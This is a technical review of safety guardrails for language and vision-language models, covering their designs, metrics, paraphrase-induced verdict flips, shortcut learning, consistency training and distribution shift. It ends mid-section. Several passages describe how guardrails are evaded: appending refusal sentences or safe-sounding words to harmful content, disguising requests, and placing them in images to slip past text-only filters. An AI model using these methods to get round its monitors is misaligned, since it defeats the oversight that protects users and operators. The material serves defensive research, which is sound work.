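# Robustness, explanation and policy change in safety guardrails for language and vision-language models

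## What is a safety guardrail, and how does it reach a verdict?

A safety guardrail, also called a guard model, is a separate model that checks whether an AI system's inputs or outputs break a safety policy, the written rules on which content the operator allows. The AI system is usually a large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, or a vision-language model (VLM), which accepts images as well as text. The guardrail's decision, called the verdict, is normally a single word, safe or unsafe, sometimes with the category of rule that the content violates.

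The software around the guardrail determines what happens after an unsafe verdict. It may log the message or send it to a human reviewer. Often it discards the reply and shows a stock sentence instead. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety measures), gives the example "Sorry, I cannot assist with that".

Developers also train the protected model itself to behave well, for instance by showing it good answers or rewarding answers that human raters prefer. This training changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. A guardrail works while the system is in use and doesn't change those parameters. *Foundation Models as Guardrails* (Nguyen, Kavumba and colleagues, 2025) points out that an operator can therefore update or replace a guardrail without retraining the model.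 Either layer can also fail without the other, and Wang and colleagues count a jailbreak as successful only when the guardrail lets the exchange through and the model produces harmful content.

### Before the model, after it, or both

An input filter checks the user's prompt before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the model's reply before it reaches the user. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) calls these tasks prompt moderation and response moderation, and defines response moderation as judging whether the reply is unsafe *given the prompt*. The prompt matters because a reply like "yes, that dose is enough" is harmless or alarming depending on the question.

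Operators can filter inputs, outputs or both. According to the model card for Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, an input filter catches unsafe content before the model generates a reply, while an output filter lets the model respond well to a harmful question. For example, someone who asks how to hurt themselves may get a kind and sensible answer that an input filter would have prevented. In Meta's internal tests, input filtering reduced safety violations more than output filtering did, but it also raised the overall refusal rate more.

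Chatbots display their replies word by word, so an output filter that needs the complete reply gives its verdict after the user has read most of it. One version of Qwen3Guard, a guardrail family from Alibaba's Qwen team, therefore scores each token (a word or piece of a word) as it appears (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). Other guardrails classify the protected model's internal activity while it generates the reply.

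### Three designs

The lightest design is an encoder with a classification head. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) uses this design for LeanGuard, which is built from ModernBERT-large, a 395-million-parameter encoder. The encoder takes in the whole text at once, so each token can draw on the tokens before and after it. It condenses the result into one list of numbers, the pooled representation *h*. Three small heads each multiply *h* by a learned matrix *W* to get one number per possible label, and return the label with the largest number. One head classifies whether the request is harmful, another whether the reply complied or refused, and the third whether the reply is harmful. Refusal needs its own head because a refusal of a harmful request is a safe reply. In training, the encoder sees only texts and their correct labels, and it can't return a label for which it has no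 head.

A generative guardrail is a language model that writes its verdict as text. Qwen3Guard's input, for example, contains a task description, the policy, the list of categories, the conversation and instructions on the format of the answer. The model continues this text one token at a time. When Meta's sample code gives Llama Guard 4 a question about making a bomb, the model writes "unsafe" and, on the next line, "S9", the code for indiscriminate weapons. Because the model assigns a probability to every candidate token, software can also read the probability of "unsafe". Even when the input includes a policy, the model may not apply it, because training may have already fixed the categories.

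A reasoning guardrail writes a rationale before its verdict. In Na's notation, the model generates a chain of tokens *r* from the input *x*, each token conditioned on those before it, and then draws the verdict *y* from *P*(*y* | *x*, *r*), so the verdict depends, at least formally, on the rationale as well as the input. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, takes a policy and a piece of content, writes out its reasoning and ends with a conclusion. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) contrasts this with traditional classifiers, which never see the policy and have to infer it from thousands of labelled examples.

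A guardrail that writes a rationale of *T* tokens before its verdict runs its network about *T* + 1 times, while an encoder runs once. For a rationale of about a hundred tokens and a network three times the encoder's size, Na estimates a roughly hundredfold difference in computation, and disputes that the extra work improves accuracy. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

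Large operators reduce the compute needed by combining guardrail designs in stages. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers over everything and passes only the relevant content to a reasoning model. In some recent launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute. Anthropic's production system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) starts with a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the protected model's internal activity, and uses a heavier ensemble as its second stage.

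### The main families

Meta's Llama Guard set the pattern for guardrails that write their verdict as text. The newest version, Llama Guard 4, has 12 billion parameters, reads text and several images at once, and sorts violations into 14 categories. Older releases remain in wide use. *UniGuard* (2026), a paper from October, still uses Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard as its standard baselines.

Google's *ShieldGemma* page lists ShieldGemma 1, a text model available in sizes of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and ShieldGemma 2, a 4-billion-parameter model for images. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) covers both the images that a generator produces and those that users give to a VLM.

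WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024, detects harmful prompts, harmful replies and refusals. Its training data, WildGuardMix, contains about 92,000 labelled examples, with both ordinary prompts and jailbreaks.

IBM's Granite Guardian judges whether a text meets a given criterion and answers yes or no, with or without a written reasoning trace. Users can choose from IBM's criteria or write their own. IBM also offers a 38-million-parameter filter for hate, abuse and profanity, for uses where speed matters most. IBM (2026) released the current version, 4.1, in April. It is far better than version 3.3 at checking a text against several instructions at once, but slightly worse on IBM's safety tests, with an F1 score (explained below) of 0.79 against 0.81.

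Qwen3Guard comes in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters and supports 119 languages and dialects. It has a third label, controversial, for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on whose rules apply. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, with 20 or 120 billion parameters, accepts only text, according to the *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025), and requires the developer to supply the policy. LlavaGuard, a set of VLMs fine-tuned on human-labelled images, assesses images and returns a safety rating, a violation category and a written rationale.

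### Scores, thresholds and the trouble with rare events

Most of these models can supply a number as well as a word. The score runs from 0 to 1, and here a high score means harm (some models score safety instead, which reverses everything). The threshold is the cut-off that turns the score into a verdict. If the operator lowers it, the guardrail catches more unsafe messages and flags more innocent ones. Four quantities describe the result:

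- Recall is the share of unsafe inputs that the guardrail catches.
- The false-positive rate is the share of safe inputs that it wrongly flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are unsafe.
- F1 combines precision and recall in one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is high only when both are.

Recall and the false-positive rate depend on the guardrail and its threshold. Precision also depends on how common unsafe messages are, so it can be low even when recall is high and the false-positive rate is low. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 messages, of which 1% are unsafe, and its guardrail has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The guardrail catches 9,000 of the 10,000 unsafe messages, but it also flags 49,500 of the 990,000 safe ones. Only 9,000 of the 58,500 flagged messages are unsafe, so precision is about 15%.

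Cutting the false-positive rate to 1% reduces false alarms to 9,900 and raises precision to about 48%, so slightly more than half of the flags are still false alarms. The table repeats the calculation for other mixes of traffic, with recall fixed at 90%.

| Unsafe share of messages | False-positive rate | Unsafe messages caught | Safe messages flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% | 0.26 |
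| 1% | 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% | 0.62 |
| 8% | 5% | 72,000 | 46,000 | 61% | 0.73 |
| 50% | 5% | 450,000 | 25,000 | 95% | 0.92 |

The 8% row uses the *PreAct-Bench* (2026) estimate of the share of real user queries that are malicious. The last row resembles a test set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe items, where the guardrail's F1 is 0.92. At the same threshold, its F1 is 0.26 on traffic where one message in a hundred is unsafe.

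False-positive rates vary widely in practice. Meta reports a recall of 69% and a false-positive rate of 11% for Llama Guard 4 as an output filter on English text. In the million-message example, those rates would give a precision of about 6%, though everyday messages are probably easier to judge than Meta's test items. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports classifiers that raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. Those classifiers screen for a narrow band of severe harm, which makes a low rate easier to reach than with Llama Guard 4's 14 broad categories.

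For this reason operators often fix the false-positive rate they can tolerate and then measure recall at that rate. Na measures guardrails this way and notes that moving the threshold changes little if a model gives nearly every input a score very close to 0 or 1.

Published F1 scores can also depend on how a guardrail treats controversial content. Qwen3Guard has a strict mode, which counts such content as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts it as safe. On ToxicChat, a benchmark of real user queries to an open chatbot, the 8-billion-parameter model scores 68.9 out of 100 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, another safety benchmark, strict mode does better, with 91.4 against 76.0. The headline average of 90.0 over seven English prompt benchmarks uses the better mode for each one, which an operator can't do with live traffic. In a single mode, the model averages about 86, slightly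 below the 87.0 that the Qwen team reports for PolyGuard, a multilingual guardrail.

### Whose refusal was it?

All these numbers measure a guardrail by itself. Safety figures for a deployed system usually measure the guardrail and the protected model together, and the model also refuses some requests. If a system refuses 70 out of 100 harmful requests, the guardrail may have stopped all 70 or none.

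Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated the guardrail's refusals from the model's. When the guardrail in their set-up blocks a prompt, the software returns a fixed refusal sentence and never queries the model, so no prompt can produce both kinds of refusal. They counted a reply as a guardrail block if it matched the fixed sentence exactly. An LLM judge then identified refusals among the remaining replies, and they attributed those to the model. The guardrail's share is its blocks divided by all refusals.

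Evaluators put WildGuard in front of two open VLMs and sent 100 harmful requests per condition, in disguised wording. WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 of them and the models themselves refused another 34 to 44, so WildGuard accounted for 41–45% of the requests stopped. When the evaluators let WildGuard read the plain request behind the disguise, which no deployed guardrail could do, it blocked 98 and its share rose to 99%. When they moved the request into an image, WildGuard blocked none, because it reads only text. A table that reported only the system's total refusals would not show how many came from the guardrail and how many from the model.

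A related test on one VLM put the requests in images. A system with a multimodal guardrail refused all 100 requests, and a system with a text-only guardrail refused 91. The multimodal guardrail produced 99 of its system's 100 refusals, while the text-only guardrail produced none of the 91.

The share does not measure how much harm a guardrail prevents, since the model might have refused many of the blocked requests anyway. To measure that, Zhang and colleagues compared each system with the same model without a guardrail. WildGuard lowered the rate of successful attacks by 9 to 20 percentage points when it read what the attacker sent, and by 38 to 59 points when it read the plain request. Because the comparison used two models and 100 prompts per condition, the exact percentages should not be carried over to other systems, but evaluators can reuse the counting method with almost no extra work.

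### Three open problems

Nguyen and colleagues at SB Intuitions in Tokyo name robustness, interpretability and policy adaptation as the open challenges for guardrails. They define robustness as withstanding attacks, meaning that accuracy should hold up, or at worst decline gradually, when someone tries to evade the guardrail. That definition is a little narrow, because the verdict can also change when a user rewords an innocent question.

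They use "interpretability" to mean that a person can audit the reasoning behind a verdict, which may be a legal requirement in fields such as healthcare. They place much of their hope in written rationales and explicit logical rules, which would let an auditor check that enforcement matches the intent of the policy. A written rationale allows this check only if it describes what actually produced the verdict.

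Their survey gives policy adaptation the least space, and mostly covers updating rules when new attacks appear and extending one set of rules across text, images, audio and video. But operators also change their rules for reasons unrelated to attacks, such as a new law or a product for children. A traditional classifier holds its policy only in its trained parameters, so, as OpenAI notes, each such change requires retraining.

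## Why can a paraphrase change the verdict?

A label flip is a change in a guardrail's verdict after a rewording that keeps the meaning. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) introduces the idea with two harmless refusals, "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations". One guardrail gave the first a safety score of 0.98 and the second 0.41, where a higher score means safer. At the usual threshold of 0.5, it would pass the first and block the second.

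Verdicts can also change when the software adds retrieved documents to the input or when the operator rewords the policy. In a label flip, only the wording of the judged text changes.

### How a guardrail learns cues instead of meaning

Training adjusts a guardrail's parameters until its verdicts match the labels on its training examples. Any feature of the text that correlates with the label can help it match them, whether or not the feature has anything to do with harm. If most of the unsafe examples are commands and most of the safe ones are questions, a guardrail can do well by telling commands from questions. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Tests don't reveal it if the test examples follow the same pattern.

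*Shortcut Learning in Safety* (Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2025) found that pattern in WildGuard's training data. For each word *w* and label *y*, the paper calculates the local mutual information, *p*(*w*, *y*) × log(*p*(*y* | *w*) / *p*(*y*)). The first factor is how often the word and the label occur together, and the logarithm measures how much the word raises the probability of the label. Suppose half of all examples are safe. A word that occurs in 10% of examples, 90% of them safe, scores 0.09 × log 1.8, or about 0.053. A word that occurs in 0.1% of examples, all of them safe, scores only 0.0007. By this measure, the five strongest signs of a safe prompt were "?", "I", "What", "How" and "can".

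They then tested whether guardrails rely on such words. They made meaningless lists of words associated with the harmful label, and WildGuard and NVIDIA's NemoGuard generally rejected more of the lists as they grew longer. When they added safe-sounding words to 683 harmful prompts, the number wrongly accepted rose to 20 for WildGuard and 135 for NemoGuard.

A guardrail can also learn a shortcut from labels that are all correct. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports that WildGuardMix contains 21,286 replies to harmful prompts, and that all 10,651 refusals among them are labelled "unharmful". WildGuard's training data therefore had no examples of a reply that refuses and then helps anyway, and refusal wording became evidence of safety. Feng and colleagues added a refusal sentence to harmful replies and left the rest unchanged. For 38% of the 282 harmful replies,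 at least one of three such sentences changed WildGuard's verdict to unharmful, compared with under 1% for three unrelated sentences. Two guardrails trained on data from Aegis2 changed their verdicts on only about 5%, close to their rate with unrelated sentences. Aegis2's creators had added 5,200 safe replies that respond to harmful requests in varied ways.

This would fit the opening pair, since the apology is a stock refusal and the other sentence contains the word "unsafe". But Pinneri and Louizos did not isolate the cause of that gap, so the explanation is a guess.

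Large general-purpose models also rely on certain words as cues. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) asked Claude Haiku 5.5 to label comments. It called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but changed its answer when "they" replaced "you". Among news comments that human raters considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without a "you" and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10% of these groups, respectively.

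Guardrails respond to more than individual words. XSTest is a test set of harmful prompts and harmless ones that look dangerous. Tasawong and colleagues report that safe-sounding words make up 36% of the words in its harmful prompts and 29% in its harmless ones, yet WildGuard still catches 91.5% of the harmful prompts. Arbiter, a newer guardrail from *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), wrongly flags only 4.8% of the harmless ones, such as prompts that use "kill" to mean stopping a computer process. This figure may make Arbiter look slightly better than it is. The version tested has WildGuardMix in its name, which suggests it was trained on that dataset, and XSTest's harmless prompts have similar wording to WildGuardMix's safe examples.

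### Counting the flips

To measure flips at scale, Pinneri and Louizos took prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about hateful statements on minority groups, and had Qwen 1.5, a small language model, write the responses. They then instructed the same model to rephrase each response while keeping its meaning and tone, and it discarded any rewordings it classified as different in meaning. Six guardrails scored the remaining responses: Llama Guard 3 with 1 and 8 billion parameters (1B and 8B), Granite Guardian 3.1 (2B and 8B) and ShieldGemma (2B and 9B).

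The label flip rate is the share of original responses for which at least one paraphrase gets the opposite verdict. Pinneri and Louizos calculated it separately for three bins, according to the safety score of the original:

| Guardrail | Confidently unsafe (0–0.25) | Ambiguous (0.25–0.75) | Confidently safe (0.75–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
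| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

Flips in the ambiguous bin are expected, since a small change in score is enough to cross the threshold. More interestingly, rewording often changed confident unsafe verdicts but almost never changed confident safe ones.

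The 50% figure for Llama Guard 3 8B in the unsafe column probably rests on about 20 responses or fewer, and with 20 responses the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 30% to 70%. Pinneri and Louizos report percentages without counts, but some of the counts can be estimated from the percentages. Of all the responses that Llama Guard 3 8B scored below 0.5, 59.09% flipped, and the simplest fraction that rounds to this is 13/22. The other five guardrails' rates below 0.5 fit 31/39, 29/43, 47/59, 7/11 and 19/32. Any one of these could be a coincidence, or the true counts could be a multiple of the fraction, but six in a row would be odd if the groups held hundreds of responses. The safe bins were far larger. Granite Guardian 8B's rate of 0.06% needs at least 1,500 responses, because one flip in a smaller bin would give a higher percentage.

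Chance alone would also produce part of the contrast. If wording adds noise to the scores and nearly all responses are harmless, the few that score below 0.25 will include those whose wording happened to lower their scores most, and almost any rewording would raise them. A set also counts as flipped if any one of its paraphrases flips, so if each paraphrase had an independent 2% chance of flipping, a set of ten would count as flipped 18% of the time.

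*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) tested guardrails that check an AI agent's actions before the agent takes them, and controlled for noise. The study ran 19 guardrails on 1,220 recorded steps and reworded the users' requests in six ways in English, including typos, a casual style and a human paraphrase. It also ran a placebo that changed only the spacing. The placebo changed 12.7% of the verdicts of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. For every general-purpose model, rewording changed at most 1.4 percentage points more verdicts than the placebo did. The largest excess was 3.5 points, for ShieldAgent, a model built for judging agents. Translating the requests into other languages had a larger effect.

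This does not overturn the findings of Pinneri and Louizos. Demirkiran and Ernstberger reworded only the request, not the action being judged, and their strongest guardrail gave the same verdicts without the request. But the result does show the value of a placebo. *Guarding the Meaning* lacks one, so some of the flips in the table may be noise that any trivial edit would cause.

### Does a paraphrase keep the correct verdict?

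A flip is an error only if both wordings deserve the same verdict, so identifying errors depends first on the judge that decides whether two sentences have the same meaning. Pinneri and Louizos tested their judge on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. When it answered that two sentences had the same meaning, it was right 64% of the time. The precision of over 90% that they cite applies only to the 24 answers that the judge gave with at least 98% probability.

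The 64% precision is probably too low an estimate for this use. As with rare unsafe messages, precision falls when true matches are rare, and only a quarter of the test pairs were equivalent. A model told to paraphrase will produce equivalent sentences more often than that. If four out of five candidates were sound, the same judge would reach a precision of about 96%. But a failed paraphrase is usually close in meaning to the original, so it is harder to spot than an unrelated sentence.

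Two sentences can make the same point and differ in how offensive they are, so even a perfect judge of meaning could not establish that a paraphrase should get the same verdict as the original. Detoxification research depends on this difference. *CausalDetox* (2026) uses a language model to write one toxic and one non-toxic paraphrase of the same sentence, and *LLM in the Loop* (2025) describes a way to remove the toxicity from a text while keeping its meaning. Pinneri and Louizos asked for paraphrases in the same tone, which helps, but they told the judge to ignore style.

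Some of the published examples look doubtful because the paraphrase may change the meaning. Llama Guard 3 8B gave "They are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions" a safety score of 0.50 and "They should go back to their own country" 0.02. The plainer sentence is a familiar xenophobic taunt, and a human moderator might well treat the two differently. "Don't let anyone in" scored 0.21 and "Prevent any unauthorized access" 0.90, but these are different instructions.

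The most convincing evidence comes from a smaller test with refusals and expressions of agreement that people wrote and checked by hand, so errors by the judge can't explain the results. Averaged over many prompts, every refusal got a safety score of at least 0.95 from Llama Guard 3 8B. Yet for some individual prompts, rewording the refusal changed the score by more than 0.9. Most rewordings of a refusal therefore don't affect the verdict, but a few change it completely.

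### Training for consistency

Pinneri and Louizos propose a repair that needs no human labels, called consistency training. For each set of *n* paraphrases, the guardrail's own scores *p*₁ to *p*ₙ determine one target, *p̂*. Training then minimises the average distance of the scores from that target:

*L* = (1/*n*) Σ |*p*ᵢ − *p̂*|

The training changes only a small set of added parameters (a method called LoRA), which keeps it cheap enough for a single graphics processor.

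Using the mean or the median as the target *p̂* lowered accuracy on BeaverTails, a benchmark of replies with human safety labels. Pinneri and Louizos use a skew-aware target instead. Suppose five paraphrases get the safety scores 0.98, 0.95, 0.93, 0.41 and 0.30.

1. Convert each score to a logit, *z* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which spreads out the values near 0 and 1. The logits are 3.892, 2.944, 2.587, −0.364 and −0.847.
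2. Find the quartiles: *Q*₁ = −0.364, *Q*₂ (the median) = 2.587 and *Q*₃ = 2.944.
3. Calculate Bowley's skewness, (*Q*₃ + *Q*₁ − 2*Q*₂) / (*Q*₃ − *Q*₁), which is −0.78 here. The negative sign means that the scores have a long tail on the low side.
4. For a low-side tail, take the 75th percentile as the target, for a high-side tail the 25th, and for a roughly symmetric set the 40th.

The target is therefore 0.95, compared with a mean of 0.71 and a median of 0.93. The loss is 0.248, almost all of it from the scores 0.41 and 0.30, which training pushes up towards 0.95.

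Raising the two low scores is right only if the response is safe, which the method cannot check. If the response is a harmless refusal, the low scores are mistakes and training removes them. If it is a veiled insult that three of the wordings disguised, the low scores were correct, and training teaches the guardrail to miss the insult in every wording. Pinneri and Louizos call their target conservative, which is true when most scores are low and a few are high: the mirror-image scores 0.02, 0.05, 0.07, 0.59 and 0.70 give a target of 0.05. In the worked example, though, the target is more lenient than the mean or the median, because the rule in effect follows the majority. A cautious rule would take the lowest score, but it would raise more false alarms.

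If a guardrail is usually wrong about some kind of response, training it to judge paraphrases consistently will make it wrong every time. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) names this danger in its title, for language models in general. Other versions of the technique give the model a more reliable answer to learn from. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), the model answers a clean prompt, then learns to give the same answer when a jailbreak surrounds that prompt. The researchers know which prompt is clean, but they have no similar reason to trust one paraphrase over another.

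A model can also minimise a consistency loss by giving every input the same score. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model that learned to answer "Yes" to every question about a medical image, which reduced its accuracy to chance. To prevent this, the paper adds a second loss term that rewards correct answers. Pinneri and Louizos saw a milder form of the problem with the mean target, which pushed safety scores upwards until some guardrails no longer rated any response as confidently unsafe.

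### What the training changed

The main result, a 58% fall in the label flip rate, weights the three bins equally, so a bin of perhaps 20 responses counts as much as one of 1,500 or more. Training also moves responses between bins, which can lower the rates without changing any verdict. Pinneri and Louizos show this with temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a constant and so can't move a score across 0.5. It cut the average binned flip rate from 36% to 21%.

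Splitting the responses at the threshold avoids that problem. The table gives flip rates before and after training, separately for responses each guardrail scored as unsafe (below 0.5) and as safe, along with accuracy on BeaverTails.

| Guardrail | Flips, scored unsafe | Flips, scored safe | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 59.1% → 50.0% | 0.54% → 1.59% | 72.5% → 74.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 79.5% → 36.8% | 1.29% → 2.90% | 68.7% → 72.0% |
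| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 79.7% → 65.4% | 1.48% → 2.33% | 80.8% → 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 67.4% → 46.8% | 4.28% → 3.63% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 59.4% → 35.7% | 1.09% → 1.78% | 47.7% → 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 63.6% → 33.8% | 0.84% → 3.56% | 48.0% → 49.1% |

After training, unsafe verdicts became more stable for all six guardrails, and safe verdicts became less stable for five of them. The increases in the flip rate for safe verdicts look small, but they apply to most of the responses. The flip rate for unsafe verdicts may also have fallen because the models flagged more responses, not because fewer verdicts flipped. For Llama Guard 3 1B, that rate fell from 79.49% to 36.78%, which would fit 31 flips out of 39 unsafe verdicts before training and 32 out of 87 after. If those are the real counts, the trained model flagged more than twice as many responses, and the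 number that flipped hardly changed. Only the original counts could confirm this.

Accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points on average (the 2.5% in the paper's abstract is a relative gain). That is a good result for training without labels, and the best evidence that the method does more than make the scores uniform. ShieldGemma's figures are hard to interpret, and its consistency means little in this set-up, because it was right less than half the time on a two-way decision, both before and after training.

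The results on calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy, are mixed. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of verdicts with similar confidence. This error fell most for Llama Guard 3 1B, from 0.283 to 0.185, but rose for both Granite Guardian models, from 0.047 to 0.089 in the smaller one.

Pinneri and Louizos also tested styles absent from training: Shakespearean, legalese, overly dramatic and pirate talk. After training, flip rates in the confidently unsafe bin fell for all six guardrails. In the confidently safe bin they rose for three, from 6.5% to 10.0% for Llama Guard 3 8B, from 13.3% to 17.0% for Llama Guard 3 1B and from 18.9% to 26.9% for Granite Guardian 8B. Even before training, these rates were many times higher than the rates under 1% for ordinary paraphrases, so an unusual style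 is far more likely to flip a safe verdict than a plain rewording is. One small model wrote all the ordinary paraphrases, for both training and testing, so the gains on them may partly reflect how that model paraphrases.

### Repairs that target the cues

Consistency training doesn't require knowing which cue misleads the guardrail, but when the cue is known, more direct repairs are possible. Feng and colleagues attached an on–off switch to each attention head and neuron in a guardrail, froze the model's own parameters, and trained the switches to find the components that produce the refusal shortcut. They then turned those components off permanently. Across seven guardrails, the share of harmful replies that an opening refusal sentence could disguise fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, while the average F1 on unaltered replies fell by 0.3 points. The repair also worked when the refusal sentence appeared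 elsewhere in the reply, but a different shortcut would need its own search.

Tasawong and colleagues tried a correction that needs no training. They shuffled the words of a prompt, which destroys its meaning but keeps its keywords, and subtracted part of the shuffled prompt's score from the original score. This reduced the influence of harmful-sounding words. WildGuard's average precision rose from 69.2% to 73.9%, but its recall fell from 93.6% to 89.1%. The keywords had been misleading in some cases and useful in others, and subtraction reduced their influence in both.

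Another approach is to choose training examples that make the shortcut useless. *The Illusion of Intent* studies linear probes, the type of classifier that Anthropic uses as a first stage. When telltale words were removed, the probes' AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one, fell from 1.0 to below 0.10. The paper proposes training on pairs of prompts that share vocabulary but differ in intent. This complements paraphrase training, which teaches a guardrail to ignore differences in wording but does not teach it which differences matter. So far, the only evidence for training on such pairs is a small pilot study.

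*Safety Reconstructed* blames the training objective itself. A guardrail that learns to predict one verdict token needs only enough evidence to separate the labels, and a single phrase may do. Its alternative, LLaDA-Guard, hides parts of the text and measures how well the model can fill them in, once on the assumption that the text is safe and once on the assumption that it is unsafe. The score is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

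*s* = log *p*(text | unsafe) − log *p*(text | safe)

Every word contributes to LLaDA-Guard's score, where positive means unsafe, so one telling phrase should carry less weight. LLaDA-Guard is better calibrated than Qwen3Guard (expected calibration error of 0.088 against 0.138), but that does not guarantee fewer flips, as temperature scaling shows. The new objective also does not correct the training data. About 29% of LLaDA-Guard's training examples come from WildGuardMix, where no harmful reply to a harmful prompt contains a refusal, so the model will still assign the words of a refusal a much higher probability under "safe".

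## Why do guardrails fail on inputs unlike their training data?

A paraphrase test changes only the wording of a text, but much more changes at once when a guardrail is in use. New users arrive, some write in other languages, and the software may paste documents around their messages. A difference between a model's training inputs and the inputs it receives in use is called a distribution shift.

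Let *x* be an input and *y* its correct verdict under the operator's policy. A shift between training and deployment can change how often each input occurs, *p*(*x*), the share of inputs that are unsafe, *p*(*y*), or the correct verdict for a given input, *p*(*y* | *x*).

- **Input shift:** *p*(*x*) changes and *p*(*y* | *x*) does not. The chatbot opens in Malaysia and pupils write in Malay. A threat is still a threat, but the guardrail saw few Malay threats in training, so its recall may fall.
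- **Prevalence shift:** *p*(*y*) changes, while the safe messages and the unsafe ones each look as they did before. If the unsafe share falls from 1% to 0.1%, recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, but precision falls from 48% to 8%.
- **Policy shift:** *p*(*y* | *x*) changes. The school bans all discussion of alcohol, so a question about how wine ferments is now unsafe. The guardrail gives the same verdict as yesterday, and the verdict is now wrong.

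An operator can handle a prevalence shift by moving the threshold, but an input shift usually requires new training examples, and a policy shift requires new rules or labels. Many studies of distribution shift mix these three kinds of shift.

### From Reddit posts to chat logs

In *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, Zhang and Ren (2025) trained a detector for text about self-harm on Reddit posts, labelling those from a suicide support forum as self-harm and those from a forum for teenagers as harmless. On held-out posts from the same two forums, the detector's recall was 96% and its precision 98%. On 20,000 prompts and replies from logs of LLM use, recall fell to 36% and precision to 30%.

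Precision and recall fell for different reasons. Self-harm was rare enough in the logs to explain the low precision. The published percentages fit one set of counts, in which 89 of the 20,000 log entries were about self-harm and the detector caught 32 of them and raised 74 false alarms. If it had kept its Reddit recall and false-positive rate, it would have caught about 85 and raised about 350 false alarms, a precision of about 20%. Its false-positive rate improved, from 1.8% on Reddit to 0.4% on the logs.

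Rarity can't explain the fall in recall, because recall depends only on the unsafe entries. Those entries must have looked different from the Reddit posts, or the labels must have meant something different. Both are likely. A post's forum determined its label in training, whereas the log labels required a unanimous vote of five annotators. (The paper also prints an F1 of 16.42 for the logs. Its own precision and recall give 32.8, so the calculation seems to have lost its factor of 2.)

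Zhang and Ren suspected that machine-written text was part of the problem. When they had a small paraphrasing model rewrite the Reddit test posts, recall fell from 96% to 70% while the false-positive rate barely changed. This is only partial evidence, because in the one published example of a post the detector missed after rewriting, the paraphrase had also dropped the writer's remark about feeling alone.

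To repair the detector, they ran it on log data, had people check what it flagged, and added the false alarms to the training data as a third, "neutral" class. The retrained detector caught 83 of the 89 entries with 18 false alarms. The rise in recall is surprising, since every added example was harmless. Perhaps the original detector had mostly learned to tell two forums apart, and a third kind of text made that less useful. The new examples came from the same logs as the test entries, so the result is evidence that a detector can adapt to one service's traffic, but it is weak evidence about how the detector would perform on another service.

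### Recognising the dataset instead of the harm

Classifiers can take the same shortcut on publicly available safety datasets as on the two forums. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 of these datasets, totalling about 105,000 prompts. Six contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier that recognises a prompt's source can often predict its label.

The usual test holds back a random part of the pooled data, so every dataset appears in both training and testing. Fomin instead left out one dataset at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the one left out. With linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC fell from 0.996 in the usual test to 0.912 on left-out datasets, meaning the share of harmful–harmless pairs that the probe ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four language models, the AUROC fell by 8 to 16.5 points. Accuracy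 on one of the larger datasets fell from 94.5% to 69.1%.

Fomin then tried seven standard remedies, such as giving some training examples more weight. The best raised accuracy by 0.7 points. The worst, which removed the parts of the model's internal activity that best identified the source dataset, lowered it by 1.75. That remedy raised accuracy by 21 points on one left-out dataset and lowered it by 34 on another, so some of what identifies a dataset probably also identifies harm.

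Leaving a dataset out of training can also remove a definition of "malicious". Some of the 18 datasets contain plain harmful requests, while others contain attempts to override a model's instructions. A probe trained without examples of one kind labelled malicious is unlikely to flag it, so part of the measured gap may be due to a policy shift, meaning a change in what counts as malicious.

### Contamination or harder prompts?

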